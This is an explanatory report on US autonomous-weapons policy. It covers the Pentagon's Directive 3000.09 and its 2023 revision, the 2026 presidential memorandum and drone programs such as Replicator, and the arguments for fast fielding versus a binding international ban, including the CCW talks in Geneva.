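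The second approval requires evidence as well as plans. Trials must have shown that trained operators can use the Sandpiper with appropriate judgment and within the law. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including ways an enemy might fool the classifier. Engineers must have demonstrated that they can correct unintended behavior quickly, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the drone's surroundings or data that could make it fail. The Pentagon's lawyers take part in a full legal review.

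Suppose the officials approve the Sandpiper for open water, and a year later a commander wants to use it in a crowded strait or against trucks on a coastal road. If the new setting or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved, the weapon needs both approvals again before the commander may proceed.

Now suppose the Navy builds a version that only protects uncrewed American vessels from explosive drone boats, with an operator watching who can stop it. This version needs no senior review, although it might use the same classifier and meet the same fishing boats. Under the directive, the operator and the defensive setting in effect take the place of that review.

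If war broke out before the second approval, any of the four reviewing officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review because of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or put a time limit on the waiver. The deputy secretary can waive only the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The Navy would still have to test the Sandpiper and complete a legal review, and its crews would still have to obey the law of war. But three senior officials outside the program would no longer have to be satisfied that these requirements had been met.

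### What changed in 2023

The 2012 directive had the same basic structure. Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite, said beforehand that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. Officials wanted to fix outdated review processes and account for newer AI initiatives, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update*.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24. The additions include a flow chart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group of officials from across the Pentagon who support the reviewers. Military offices can ask the group whether a weapon needs review. The new version specifies when a modified weapon has to go back for approval, and it requires developers to limit where a weapon attacks as well as for how long.

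It also incorporates the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governability principle restricts weapons the most, because it requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Officials called the update a clarification. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense mostly agreed, finding the new document more helpful but seeing no major new limits in it. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said the update would help the United States lead in "not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety", GovConWire reported.

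Most of the changes can fairly be called "clarification", but the change to the exemption for supervised defensive weapons looks like a real loosening. In 2012 the exemption covered only the defense of crewed platforms and bases, and the 2023 text extends it to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This extension matters more as the military buys more drones.

The 2023 directive also drops a sentence from the 2012 version that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets if they lost their communications link. This change is less serious than it looks, because a weapon designed to do this would have an autonomous mode and would still need senior review, as the Sandpiper did.

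### Objections from Human Rights Watch and Harvard

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticized the new directive soon after it came out. They credited it for showing that the Pentagon takes the subject seriously and for its new limits on design, but found it inadequate, mainly because it prohibits nothing. They want to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

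Some of their objections concern wording. The 2012 text used "shall" where the new one uses "will", which sounds less like an obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing on 30 January 2023 that the reason was the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

The critics also worried that the directive's new definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive is meant to prevent, was narrower. The old definition covered force that damaged things nobody meant to target, while the new one covers force against such things. The critics feared that this would exclude harm to civilians from strikes on the intended target. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The text mostly supports that reply, since it expressly includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

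The deletion of "control" from several passages is more revealing. One passage had required developers to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the directive still requires protection against outside interference. The official said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that focusing on judgment was cleaner. But the United States had repeatedly objected to "control" in international talks, and critics prefer the word because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it.

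Critics also object to the directive's central standard, because neither version explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. Officials can reasonably reply that no single level could suit both a ship's missile defenses and a drone over a city. The question of who decides is harder to answer. In practice the reviewing officials decide case by case, and they work for the department that wants the weapon. Outsiders have no way to tell whether these officials have ever required too little human judgment.

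The secrecy of the reviews makes this worse. In 2019, seven years after the senior review was created, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When campaigners asked again at the January 2023 briefing, the official would not comment on individual weapons. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations if no weapon had gone through the review: either no program had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or every program that did had received a waiver. In June 2026 the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

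Programs plausibly avoid the review by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets, and if so, the directive is arguably working. But officials argue that careful review works better than a ban, and the public has no example of a weapon that reviewers rejected, sent back or even approved. This seems to be the critics' best point. Officials could largely answer it by publishing the number of reviews and their outcomes, without describing the weapons.

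Congress gets more information than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Pentagon to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. This partly answers the objection that a deputy secretary could waive the review without anyone outside the Pentagon knowing.

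### The Political Declaration

The United States has promoted a similar approach abroad through the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, first presented at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorse the declaration agree that they should review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off. The declaration is broader than the directive in that it covers military AI in general, including software that only advises.

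The declaration is not legally binding. It creates no inspectors and no penalties, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty.

The State Department issued a revised version of the declaration on 9 November 2023, endorsed by a first group of other governments. The most important change was the removal of a sentence from the February text that called on states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. American policy stayed the same because the commitment in the Nuclear Posture Review still stood, but other countries did not take on that commitment by endorsing the final declaration. The sentence had also been the declaration's clearest red line, and the remaining text is mostly about good procedure.

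By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. Supporters see the declaration as evidence that dozens of countries can agree on standards while treaty talks continue slowly. Its weakness is that the governments Washington worries about most have not endorsed it, and the commitments made by those that have cannot be enforced.

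### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text was still in force in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing for Congress. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. According to Liang, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

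On 5 June, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the directive to be rewritten within 90 days and requires a review every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", for rigorous testing, and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It also holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Officials could follow it by speeding up the paperwork and leaving the safeguards alone, or they could treat the senior review as one of the barriers to remove.

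NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democrats in Congress feared the second outcome. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, made the military case for caution in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews would put American troops at risk of friendly fire, and that after an accident in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases or its right to fly there. An enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. The Pentagon should find this argument hard to dismiss, because it depends on American military power rather than on sympathy for a ban. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

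The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published Tan's suggestions for it, and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons, so Congress should know about any update. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also proposed writing the existing review process into law, which would make it harder for a future secretary to remove.

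The Pentagon is reorganizing to field these weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). A memo of 30 November schedules the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also notes that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

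Under the 2023 rules, the new command's autonomous weapons would still need the same senior review and approvals as anyone else's. But the command's approved mission is to build up uncrewed forces "rapidly", which will give its four-star commander a strong incentive to press the reviewers for quick answers or the deputy secretary for waivers.

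## The case for fielding autonomous weapons quickly

People who want autonomous weapons soon see a slow review as a danger in itself. They expect that in a war with China, American forces would lose radio contact with their drones, face more missiles than people could track, and run short of ships and aircraft before China did. They argue that weapons able to finish an attack without human help would ease each problem, but only if the military already had large numbers of them when the war began.

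Officials had made this argument before 2023. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, wrote in its *Final Report* (2021) that defending against AI-equipped enemies without using AI would be "an invitation to disaster". The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It thought the military could lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorized their use.

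The most prominent advocate in 2023 was Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-in-command. She had support in Congress, especially from members worried about China. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that examined her plans. In *Gallagher Opening Statement at Hearing on Replicator Initiative*, he offered "procuring more hard-power, faster" as a theme everyone could support. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same hearing that cheap autonomous systems were necessary to reverse a "decades-long death spiral of rising costs and shrinking quantities" in major weapons, MeriTalk reported.

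Some of the most vocal advocates also stand to profit. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, later founded a company that makes military drones. Palmer Luckey, who has argued that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank, co-founded Anduril. The company sells autonomous drones, including several that the Pentagon chose in its first big purchase. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made Luckey a co-director of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, alongside Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). These interests are a good reason to check the military argument against combat experience, though they don't refute it.

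### When jamming cuts the link

The small attack drones common in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. The link is usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to any jammer that protects the target. A pilot who loses the video five seconds before impact will probably miss a moving truck.

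Onboard guidance takes over for those last seconds. The pilot marks the truck while the picture is still good, and a small computer on the drone then follows the truck and steers the drone into it without the link.

The best public estimates of how much this helps come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar estimated that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 15% hit rate works out to about seven drones per hit on average, and a 75% rate to about 1.3.

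The true gain may be smaller, because these figures are estimates and don't come from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Crews may well save their guided drones for targets that software can follow easily, such as a vehicle in the open. The starting figure is also lower than the one in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a 2025 report for the think tank RUSI. In it, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds found that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% did reach them. If we start from that figure and take the middle of each range, the improvement falls from fivefold to two and a half times, which would still be very valuable to an army.

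The drones behind these numbers automated only a small part of each attack. A person launched the drone, flew it to the area, found the target and chose to attack it, and software did the last part of the steering. Ukraine's security service gave a similar account of Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia that Just Security uses as an example. It said that operators flew the drones and that software could keep them on a planned route if the signal dropped.

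A drone that only follows the target its pilot marked is semi-autonomous, and Directive 3000.09 already makes such weapons easy to field. The strongest evidence for onboard guidance comes from these drones. It measures how often they hit the target the pilot picked, so it provides almost no information about how often software would pick the right target.

The armies in Ukraine have also found a way to avoid jamming without AI. Some of their drones unspool a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it lets a person control the drone until impact.

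The case for letting a weapon choose its own target is stronger at long range, especially at sea. A warship moving at 20 knots covers about 37 kilometers in an hour. If a drone loses its link an hour before it arrives, nobody can mark the ship for it, and flying to the ship's last known position is not enough. The drone has to search, then either attack what it finds or give up. A cable is no use over such distances. The need to search is probably the best military argument for a truly autonomous weapon in a war over Taiwan, but the hit rates from Ukraine do not test it.

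### When defenders have seconds

A missile that skims the sea at 300 meters per second covers its last three kilometers in ten seconds. In that time, a ship's crew would have to notice it, decide it was hostile, aim and fire, probably more than once. Drones are slower, but they can arrive together. Suppose 20 approach at 50 meters per second and a radar picks them up two kilometers away. The defenders have 40 seconds, so an operator who must approve each shot has two seconds per drone.

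This argument is hard to dispute for weapons that shoot at missiles and drones, and few people do. Navies accepted it decades ago when they adopted the Phalanx. But the directive already exempts such weapons from the senior review if they are supervised defenses. Speed of engagement is therefore a good reason to buy more of these defenses, but a weaker one to loosen the rules for other weapons.

Purchasing may be the bigger obstacle. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that stop drones, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

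The argument is harder to extend to attack. An attacker can usually choose when to start, which leaves time for a person to look at the target. There are exceptions, such as a mobile missile launcher that comes out of hiding for a few minutes. Supporters of faster fielding also expect the whole battle to speed up, so that a force that waits for human approval at every step loses to one that doesn't. They might be right, but that depends on what other countries build, and people disagree about whether an arms race would follow.

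### Many cheap machines against China's numbers

China has more ships, missiles and people than the United States could bring to a war near the Chinese coast. Hicks wanted to counter this advantage with "mass of our own", using machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*).

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) sets out the logic of spreading a force's firepower over thousands of machines. Such a force loses less when the enemy destroys one of them, and gives the enemy more targets to find. It can also win on cost, because an enemy that has to fire a $1 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone loses money even when the interceptor hits. The Pentagon calls machines it can afford to lose this way "attritable".

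Autonomy matters to this plan because it reduces the number of pilots needed. If every drone needs its own pilot, flying 2,000 drones at once takes 2,000 pilots, and the military would be short of people instead of ships. Software that lets one person direct 50 drones would avoid this. But that person can't study 50 video feeds at once, so each operator can check less as the number of drones per operator grows. Experts told Bajak in 2023 that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially if the weapons fought in swarms.

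Supporters also argue that machines can keep soldiers out of danger. Hicks said that Replicator's systems would "put fewer people in the line of fire", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). Remote control already provides most of this benefit, since a soldier who steers a ground robot from a cellar is safer than one who walks in front of it. Autonomy reduces the risk further if it lets operators work from farther away or if it means fewer of them are exposed to attack.

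One weakness of the mass argument is distance. The best-known weapon that the Pentagon chose for Replicator, the Switchblade 600, flies about 40 kilometers, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Troops would have to get such drones onto Taiwan or nearby ships in time. The Congressional Research Service lists range and bad weather among its questions about the program.

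China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so the United States is unlikely to field more cheap quadcopters than China. Hicks's argument works better for a defender with a limited aim, such as sinking an invasion fleet, because that defender doesn't have to match everything China can build.

### Replicator

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 as a program to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in more than one domain (land, sea, air or space). The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, would run it. Hicks also wanted to "replicate" the purchasing method, so that later programs could go from prototype to mass production just as fast.

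"Autonomous" described Replicator's systems only loosely, so fielding thousands of them would not have meant fielding thousands of autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. The systems that officials have named include Anduril's Ghost-X, a small helicopter drone used mainly for reconnaissance, and reportedly Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed submarine. Others, such as the Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600, can carry out attacks, though Anduril says an operator makes the final decision with the Altius.

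Hicks said at first that the program would need no new money in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon then asked to move $300 million from other programs, received another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. These sums total $1 billion, the figure Asia Times gives for the program's initial funding.

The doubts that autumn came largely from people who liked the idea. In October, Gallagher complained that Congress and industry were still "without any details" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the subcommittee that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet such a schedule, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. The Congressional Research Service reported that one group of potential suppliers found the approach "very disorganized and confusing".

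Some experts also had doubts about the AI. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Bajak that the department was still struggling to adopt the previous round of machine learning. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, said the Pentagon's AI at the time helped people understand a battle and that none of it was "running around on its own".

The deadline arrived in August 2025. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that verdict from T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone part of the program until a few months earlier. Officials told MeriTalk that the team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. The exact number is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) also concluded that the program had fielded hundreds by the deadline.

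Hicks's goal was to field thousands of drones, so drones that are only under contract don't count toward it. On the public evidence, Replicator missed that goal by a wide margin. It did move faster than ordinary Pentagon purchasing, which can take a decade, and supporters say changing the purchasing method was the more important aim.

The Wall Street Journal attributed the shortfall partly to systems that were unreliable, too expensive, or too slow to make in the necessary quantity. The Pentagon had selected some that were unfinished or "existed only as a concept", according to a summary of the Journal's reporting in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine skeptical of American military interventions. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

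This software problem weakens the argument for mass more than the late deliveries do. Factories can catch up on late orders, but without software that lets a few people direct many drones, a military with thousands of them can use only as many at once as it has pilots to fly them.

The Pentagon split the work between two new organizations. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, within Special Operations Command, took over the drone part. In August 2025, a counter-drone task force took over Replicator 2, a second phase that the Pentagon had begun in September 2024 to protect bases from small drones. The task force announced its first purchase in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

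### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration kept Hicks's aims and planned for more drones. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to expand American drone manufacturing. In July Hegseth told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft, and let field commanders buy them directly. He wanted Army squads to have small attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026. The Drone Dominance program followed, with about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027.

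Most of this was about buying drones and had little to do with letting them choose targets. Drone Dominance covers small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching a camera feed. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group leads the work on larger drones that destroy themselves as they strike, according to a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Those drones make longer flights, which strengthens the case for operating them without a communications link.

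In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called for experiments with AI-enabled swarms and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven targeting software a permanent program with stable funding. Every American regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

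Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, is the fullest official statement of the case for speed. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and asserts, without giving examples, that competitors use autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. It also claims that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, which is a separate dispute.

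NSPM-11 orders an update of Directive 3000.09 and also aims to stop suppliers from slowing the military down. Under the memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that many people see the contract rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

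The memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The jamming argument favors drones that can keep fighting after they lose their link to the operator, but nobody can monitor or correct a drone during that time. The memorandum leaves officials to reconcile its requirement with the use of such drones, which they could do by limiting where and for how long the drones may operate, as the 2023 directive does.

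Later in June, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, which guides staffs in choosing what to strike. Commanders had approved the revision in April without announcing it, and the Pentagon has not released the text. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a summary by the software company SoftwareSeni, the doctrine moves people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts. A commander would watch for civilians and could veto an attack, sometimes with only seconds to decide.

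If that summary is accurate, the change is larger than anything in the 2025 drone orders. It would extend the arrangement long used for ship defenses to the choice of targets in general. But the summary is a secondhand account of an unpublished text. Doctrine also does not by itself exempt any weapon from the directive, and it is unclear how the new doctrine would work alongside it.

The rest of 2026 went largely into reorganization. In July Hegseth created the post of a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to senior leadership, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. The Autonomous Warfare Command came next. Hegseth said that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no one type of drone wins wars. Each armed service will set up its own branch of the command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth,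 service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", Vincent reported.

Hegseth's reading of the war in Ukraine seems right. Both sides keep changing their drones as the other side finds ways to stop them, so a weapon that takes ten years to buy would be obsolete by the time it arrived. But the war's lesson is also about factories, budgets and contact between engineers and soldiers, and an army could learn it thoroughly while still having a person choose every target.

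### Whether testing can keep up

It is hard to blame Replicator's delays on the review of autonomous weapons. The program's known problems were unreliable machines, slow production and missing software, and no public evidence shows that the directive's senior review held up any of its systems.

Testing could be a bottleneck. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, lists testing facilities, ranges and simulators among the Replicator program's four main challenges, and a greater tolerance for risk among the five things that helped it. Someone who wants to field weapons faster could respond by building more test ranges or by testing less.

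So far the administration has taken steps both to build up testing and to cut it. NSPM-11 calls for standard methods of testing national security AI and, if Congress provides the money, a new AI test range. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors, and the proposal to cut its budget by two-thirds came a year later. Hegseth said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that his order would save about $300 million a year. The armed services do run their own tests, but Congress created an independent office in 1983 because the services are also the customers who want the weapons.

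Supporters of fast fielding have a good argument for drones that people fly. Units can test these drones in use, as Ukrainian crews do, and a failure usually means losing one cheap drone. The argument is much weaker for weapons that select their own targets. Every copy runs the same software, so if one confuses a ferry with a warship, the whole fleet could repeat the mistake before anyone noticed. Jamming makes this worse by cutting off the operator who might have caught the first mistake.

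## The case for an international ban and binding limits

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want governments to ban some of these weapons outright and accept binding limits on the rest. They mainly argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even when it picks a lawful target. Better testing would not satisfy them, even if it stopped a drone from mistaking a ferry for a warship.

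The best-known supporters are Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. Thousands of AI researchers have signed open letters in support. In October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

### A machine that decides to kill

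Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, calls letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies "a moral red line" and says better technology can't fix the problem, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

One argument for a ban is that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a "data point", as *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to these weapons, puts it. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation". A soldier who aims at someone can see a human being and hold fire, perhaps because the person seems about to surrender. A weapon that targets people compares sensor readings, such as heat and shape, with a stored pattern and, without understanding what a life is worth, fires when the match is close enough.

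The study distinguishes the dignity argument from objections that depend on the current state of technology. Engineers might one day build software that can tell a farmer from a fighter, but the dignity argument would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake. Technical progress therefore wouldn't answer it, but no test result could settle the matter for someone who doesn't share the intuition behind it.

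Older weapons are the main difficulty for the dignity argument. An artillery crew that shells a map reference never sees the people it kills, yet few people think international law should ban artillery for that reason. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the crew at least decided to attack that place at that moment. This reply is convincing for a weapon that roams a district for hours, but weaker for one that searches a single trench for two minutes, because its commander has decided almost as much as the artillery crew did. The dignity argument therefore seems to count most when commanders leave much of the decision about where and when to attack to the weapon.

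Campaigners add that nobody might answer for an unlawful death, which is a separate dispute about law.

The scientists' best-known letter, from July 2015, relied more on practical dangers. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk (Horowitz 2016, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*). The signatories warned that autonomous weapons would become cheap, because they need no rare materials, and would reach terrorists and dictators. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* dramatized this danger. The letter called for a ban only on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would still have allowed ship defenses like the Phalanx.

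### Why supporters want a binding rule

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments will abandon voluntary norms when a war is going badly and a general asks for a weapon the norms rule out, because abandoning a norm breaks no law. Norms are easy to keep when a government gives up nothing by following them, so they matter most under this kind of pressure.

American policy since 2023 gives supporters of binding limits some evidence that a government can change the limits it sets for itself. The United States didn't need another country's consent when the State Department dropped the Political Declaration's sentence about human control of nuclear weapons within nine months, or when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons three years after its reissue.

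Treaties can fail under pressure too. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. They had to give formal notice and wait six months, and most other members stayed. A treaty binds only the countries that join and can't prevent them from leaving, but it seems to make leaving slower and more public, which has some value.

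### What the treaty would ban and what it would limit

The ICRC set out the most detailed version of the proposal in 2021, and Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also support combining a ban with binding limits.

The first part is a ban on two kinds of autonomous weapon. One kind has effects that its users cannot adequately predict or explain, for example because its software keeps learning after launch and may change what it attacks. The other kind is designed or used to target people.

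The second part would allow other autonomous weapons within limits:

- Targets: the weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles or tanks.
- Place, time and scale: users must restrict where the weapon operates, for how long, and how much force it can use, so that a person can judge the likely effects of a particular attack.
- Surroundings: users must keep the weapon away from places where civilians or civilian objects are present.
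- Supervision: a person must be able to watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

If states adopted these rules as written, the rules would probably apply to familiar weapons roughly as follows. The Sandpiper is the imaginary Navy drone whose software searches for enemy boats after the drone loses its link.

| Weapon and how it is used | What it selects by itself | Probable result |
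|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft | Allowed within limits, with sailors supervising |
| Harpy | Radars | Limited, and hard to reconcile with the supervision rule |
| Sandpiper after losing its link | Boats | Limited to water without civilian traffic, and perhaps ruled out for lack of supervision |
| Kargu-2, if it picks out people without an operator | People | Banned |
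| Altius, with an operator deciding on each target | Nothing | Outside the rules, or barely affected |
| Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | Nothing | Outside the rules |

The Harpy is a difficult case because, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the people who launched it can no longer override it once it finds a matching radar.

A ban on targeting people would still allow an autonomous drone to destroy a tank with three soldiers in it, because the software would have picked out the tank. This fits awkwardly with the dignity argument, since the soldiers would still die because an algorithm selected their tank. The ban makes more sense as a rule to prevent mistakes, because many civilians look like fighters but few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

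The proposal would restrict the US military little today, because most of its current weapons fall outside the ban. It could constrain the military much more in a war with China, where jammed drones might have to search for warships on their own. Negotiators would have to decide whether "supervision" requires a live link or only limits set before launch. Requiring a live link would forbid these drones, for which the military case is strongest, while requiring only prelaunch limits would permit them.

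### Washington's answer in 2023

In March 2023 the United States filed "draft articles" in Geneva, together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The text has more in common with the ICRC's proposal than one would expect from the public argument, since both combine prohibitions with precautions. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians or bound to cause excessive civilian harm. Its precautions include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation.

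The biggest difference is that the American text does not ban targeting people. Nearly everything it prohibits was already illegal under the law of war, so campaigners saw little benefit in it. The drafters could fairly answer that governments disagree about how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and that an agreed text would help even if it created no new duties.

The two sides also disagreed about legal force. Washington preferred non-binding norms, and was promoting the Political Declaration at the time. It did not offer the articles as treaty text. Governments can adopt non-binding norms quickly and revise them as the technology changes. Such norms also don't require the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which would be hard to get for a treaty on this subject.

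The United States still voted with the majority in December 2023, when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against it. The resolution was easy to support because it mainly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views and write a report. In December 2024 the United States also voted for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York.

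Under the Trump administration, the United States changed its vote to no in November 2025 in the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament resolutions before they reach the full assembly. It voted no again on 29 October 2026, when the committee called on the Geneva talks to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". That resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, an article from the pro-treaty group Lex International. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel also voted against it.

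The resolutions had become more demanding since 2023, which may partly explain why the United States went from voting yes that year to voting no in 2026. But none of the other four countries that voted no in 2026 had voted yes in 2023, so the change of administration probably explains more.

The 163 governments that voted for the resolution do not necessarily support a treaty, because an "instrument" can be binding or voluntary. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not vote against the resolution, but three weeks later they were among the governments resisting binding rules.

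### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each restricting a type of weapon. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They last added a protocol in 2003.

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since about 2013, and a group of government experts took over a few years later. In September 2026 the experts finished a report containing their working description of these weapons. Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). At a review conference that began on 16 November, the members had to decide what to do next.

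Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Both proposals referred to a protocol, which would be binding on the states that joined it.

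Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist explains that the count included governments that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. Although the campaign kept the count itself, the count is probably a better guide to support for a treaty than the 163 votes in New York.

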